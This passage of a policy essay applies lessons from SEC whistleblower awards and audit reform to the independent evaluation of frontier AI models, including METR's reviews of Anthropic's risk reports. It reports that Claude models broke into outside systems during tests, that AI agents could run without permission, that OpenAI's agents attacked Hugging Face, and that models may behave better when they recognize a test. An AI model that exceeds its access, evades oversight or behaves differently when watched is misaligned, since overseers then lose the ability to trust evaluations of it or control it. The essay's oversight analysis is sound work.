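The 2025 total was the lowest since 2017, and the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). In April it awarded more than $50 million to one person, who provided information early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026)). That award was about a third of the year's total.

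Smoak (2026), whose law firm represents whistleblowers, interprets the recent figures in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* as a sign that the agency has become less generous but still supports the program. Yearly totals are a poor measure of generosity because a few very large awards dominate them. The largest, in May 2023, was $279 million, more than the SEC awarded in fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined. Awards have totaled about $2.4 billion since the program began.

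An employee deciding whether to report might care more about the odds of getting an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275, so about 15 percent of those who got a final decision won an award. Most people who send tips never get a final decision. Excluding the two mass senders, the SEC received roughly 300 tips that year for every person it granted an award, although the awards were for much older tips.

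Whistleblowers' odds of receiving an award may get worse. The number of SEC enforcement actions has fallen by 40 percent in two years, and the money that violators must pay has fallen much further. Awards follow enforcement cases by several years, so the awards of 2026 mostly reflect cases from before this decline. Unless the SEC brings more cases, whistleblowers who come forward now will be competing for a share of smaller sanctions. Phillips & Cohen reported that the CFTC awarded over $193 million in fiscal 2026, more than the SEC did.

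## Applying the evidence to AI evaluation

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, publish claims about how safe those systems are. Outsiders can rarely check these claims themselves. Several governments and nonprofit groups now want independent evaluators to check them, as auditors check public companies' accounts, and face many of the choices Congress faced in 2002 and 2010.

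### Who checks frontier models in 2026

Developers do most of the testing. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, whether it could speed up AI research, and whether it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a periodic report on the risks from its models. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

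Outside evaluators work by agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR (2026) discloses that it had access for ten business days, that it took no payment, and that Anthropic could edit the published summary.

In a broader exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and information about how staff used and monitored it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make the operation hard to stop. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering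 claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. In June the European Union appointed 60 independent experts, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

The main laws mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents:

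| Law | What developers must do | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the European Commission can evaluate models itself |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | None, though large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
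| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | None |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same | Independent audits of large developers |

As of July, Illinois had the only American AI law requiring outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting safety procedures to showing that they work.

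The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a bill published by the New York State Senate. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's limit would be $1.5 billion.

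In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These are also the main elements of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB and no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

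### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic engaged METR to review the misalignment section of its August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

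Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. METR's best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

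An auditor with doubts this serious could not have given a clean opinion, and the SEC would generally have refused the accounts. METR's doubts had no such effect. Anthropic did not need METR's approval to keep using or selling the models, so METR is not a gatekeeper by Kraakman's definition.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and based its agreement partly on later tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An evaluator can therefore catch errors even with little power or access.

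In November, after Anthropic had given it much deeper access, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while the private version said it plausibly was.

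The deeper access came with less disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers could not check its reasoning. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem and argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

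### Proposals borrowed from auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors with secure access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. They define four levels of assurance, so a reader would know how thorough an audit was. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work at organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the proposal.

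California has started to build such a system. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organizations that verify AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to take steps toward selecting and regulating the verifiers, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, comes closest to a PCAOB for AI. The federal government would license and oversee the verifiers, but large developers would still hire them, much as public companies still hire their auditors. A New York bill also defines a verifier as someone the developer engages, according to the New York State Senate.

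Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who took part in a METR investigation, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. An audit law could still help with narrower claims, such as a company's description of how it monitors its models.

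Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, Anthropic can revoke its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR's reviews have been fairly critical, and these objections do not show that its findings are wrong, but an evaluator with different staff might be less candid under the same terms.

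Federal rules could also weaken oversight by replacing stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) made this objection to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and doubted that it would be better than no bill.

### Choosing, paying and replacing evaluators

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that random assignment, pooled payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together make auditors more honest, but not that any one of them would do so alone. For AI, a public body could pick the evaluator from a list of qualified ones, pay it from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests.

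Repeat tests suit AI better than they suit credit ratings, because another team can run the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available.

Advocates have taken up part of this idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, describes a framework with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as the attackers. A public fund could pay for such model use, so that evaluators wouldn't have to rely on the company they are investigating.

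Most studies found no link between auditors' consulting fees and worse audits, but they cannot rule out damage in a few important cases. This evidence is too weak to justify banning AI evaluators from all other business with the developers they evaluate. There is a simpler argument for banning evaluators from testing safeguards they designed themselves, which is that people are reluctant to expose their own mistakes.

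Anthropic's case shows how hard it may be to decide whether an evaluator is financially independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Anthropic's small share of Accenture's business does not guarantee independence, since Enron was also a small part of Andersen's business. The safeguard should therefore cover the pay and prospects of the people doing the evaluation, as the SEC's ban on paying audit partners for cross-selling does.

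Replacing the lead audit partner exposed more old errors in the United States and led to more corrections in China, but forced changes of audit firm brought no comparable gain. The evidence that rotation helps is moderately good for partners and weak for firms. An AI evaluator could replace the person in charge every few years while the rest of the team keeps its knowledge of the developer.

### Inspecting evaluators and publishing their findings

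One of the best-supported findings about the 2002 reforms is that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect improved compared with those it could not. A public inspector of AI evaluators is therefore more likely to work than limits on tenure. An inspector can also examine the work an evaluator has done since it applied for a license, whereas the license only establishes that it was competent at the time.

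Evaluators make serious mistakes. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by a single evaluation partner. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records found three of the incidents. It came across the records that led to the fourth while gathering material for an outside review by METR, so preparing for that review helped reveal an incident the first search had missed.

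An inspector should also check evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used for paid access to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems would be a more valuable target.

The lessons of the KPMG and BF Borgers cases also apply to AI evaluation. A law could make it an offense to leak which tests an evaluator will run, and inspectors could repeat some tests instead of relying on the evaluator's files.

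Publishing inspection reports did little to discipline audit firms, but this is only moderately strong evidence against publication because the reports gave no overall verdict. An AI evaluator's report should give a clear judgment and the evidence for it, and list what the developer removed from it. Cotra says published evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring friendly ones.

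Withholding evaluation reports can also mislead the public. A developer that can withdraw from an evaluation without disclosing it has the same advantage as an issuer that seeks ratings from several agencies and publishes only the best. A public register of every evaluation started would reveal withdrawals, and an outside official could settle disputes over redactions.

### Exemptions, liability and the weight of a pass

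Some companies shrank or stayed small to avoid the audit of internal controls. The evidence is mixed on whether exempt companies' accounts got worse. SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Although revenue reasonably indicates what a developer can afford, it is a poor guide to what its model can do. A better rule would require a basic check of every frontier model and a full evaluation of those that show dangerous abilities, and would provide public money to developers that can't afford to comply.

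The evidence on liability is disputed. One study found that Dodd-Frank made rating agencies too cautious, while broader tests found that ratings had become more accurate. Legislators should therefore be careful about making evaluators liable whenever a model they approved causes harm. Evaluators could protect themselves by calling every model dangerous or by refusing the work, much as rating agencies in 2010 refused to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements. Liability for fabricating results or skipping promised tests would be less likely to cause either response.

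Rules that made credit ratings work like permits may have inflated the ratings, although the evidence is uncertain because other changes in the 1970s could also explain the inflation. The closest AI equivalent is legal protection for developers that pass an evaluation. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan backed by Fathom to give companies some immunity from lawsuits if they prove that they meet safety standards. If passing could save developers billions of dollars in lawsuits, they would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

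But METR's review shows the opposite problem, which is that a developer can ignore an opinion with no legal weight. A regulator could require developers to respond to a critical report or delay a release, while granting them no immunity for a favorable one. Developers would still want to avoid critical reports, so this would work best if they could not choose the evaluator.

### Staff who report

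Paying employees to report fraud seems to expose more of it and deter some. The evidence is fairly good because it comes from several kinds of comparison. An early study found no effect from protecting whistleblowers without paying them, and AI laws have so far relied mostly on protection.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to managers or the authorities. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate independent reasons, a test similar to the one the Supreme Court applied in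 *Murray v. UBS*. In Europe, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Copying the SEC's rewards would not work with fines this small. Under the SEC's rules, an employee who reported a single violation in California would earn nothing. Reporting a repeat violation in New York that drew the maximum $3 million fine would earn between $300,000 and $900,000, which may be less than the employee stands to lose in pay and shares. An AI program would need larger fines or a fund that pays for valuable information directly.

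Securities law may fill part of the gap. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Once it is a public company, Sarbanes-Oxley will protect employees who report matters such as fraud on investors, but not those who report only a danger to the public.

### Where AI differs from company accounts

Auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI evaluators have few settled standards, so the lesson about inspection applies less strongly to them. An inspector could establish that an evaluator ran its tests and reported the results honestly, but not that they were the right tests. SEC examiners have the same problem with rating agencies. The lack of standards also strengthens the case against giving legal weight to a passed evaluation.

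AI evaluation has no equivalent of a financial restatement. The nearest case is when Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in an automated safeguard. But no rule defines when a developer must correct a published risk rating, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of how likely one was. It would therefore be hard to design bonuses for accurate evaluators, except on tests that a second team can repeat. Incident reports and repeat tests become more important, because without them nobody could tell whether a reform had worked.

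There are also few qualified evaluators. If only two or three groups can do the work, random assignment changes little, strict conflict rules may exclude the best candidates, and forced rotation may leave a developer with nobody suitable. Illinois requires auditors to be independent and experienced, but these requirements can conflict when much of the experience comes from working at or alongside AI companies. Public funding to train evaluators would have to come before strict rules on choosing and rotating them.

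Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, but AI models change within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. By the time METR published its November review of Anthropic's July models, the company had already released Claude Opus 5.5. A yearly audit like those of company accounts would often arrive too late. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of the whole company are more promising than a check of one model at its release. Rapid change also means that an evaluator's detailed knowledge goes out of date sooner, so somewhat less is lost by replacing the person in charge.

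A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes. The lesson of the KPMG case, to keep the test plan from the company's staff, applies even more strongly here, but secrecy isn't enough if the model can work out that it is being tested. A clean test result therefore deserves even less trust than a clean opinion on internal controls, and evaluators should also examine records of real use.

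Finally, investors choose whether to buy a company's shares and can demand a lower price if they distrust its auditor, but people whom an AI-assisted attack or biological weapon might harm have no such choice. Arguments for letting companies opt out of checks, or for relying on disclosure and the market, are therefore much weaker for AI. The case for having a public body choose evaluators is stronger, because neither the developer nor its customers suffer all the harm a lenient one could allow. In this respect, AI evaluation is more like Gujarat's pollution audits than audits of company accounts. But Gujarat's regulator had numerical limits on pollution and the power to close a plant that exceeded them.
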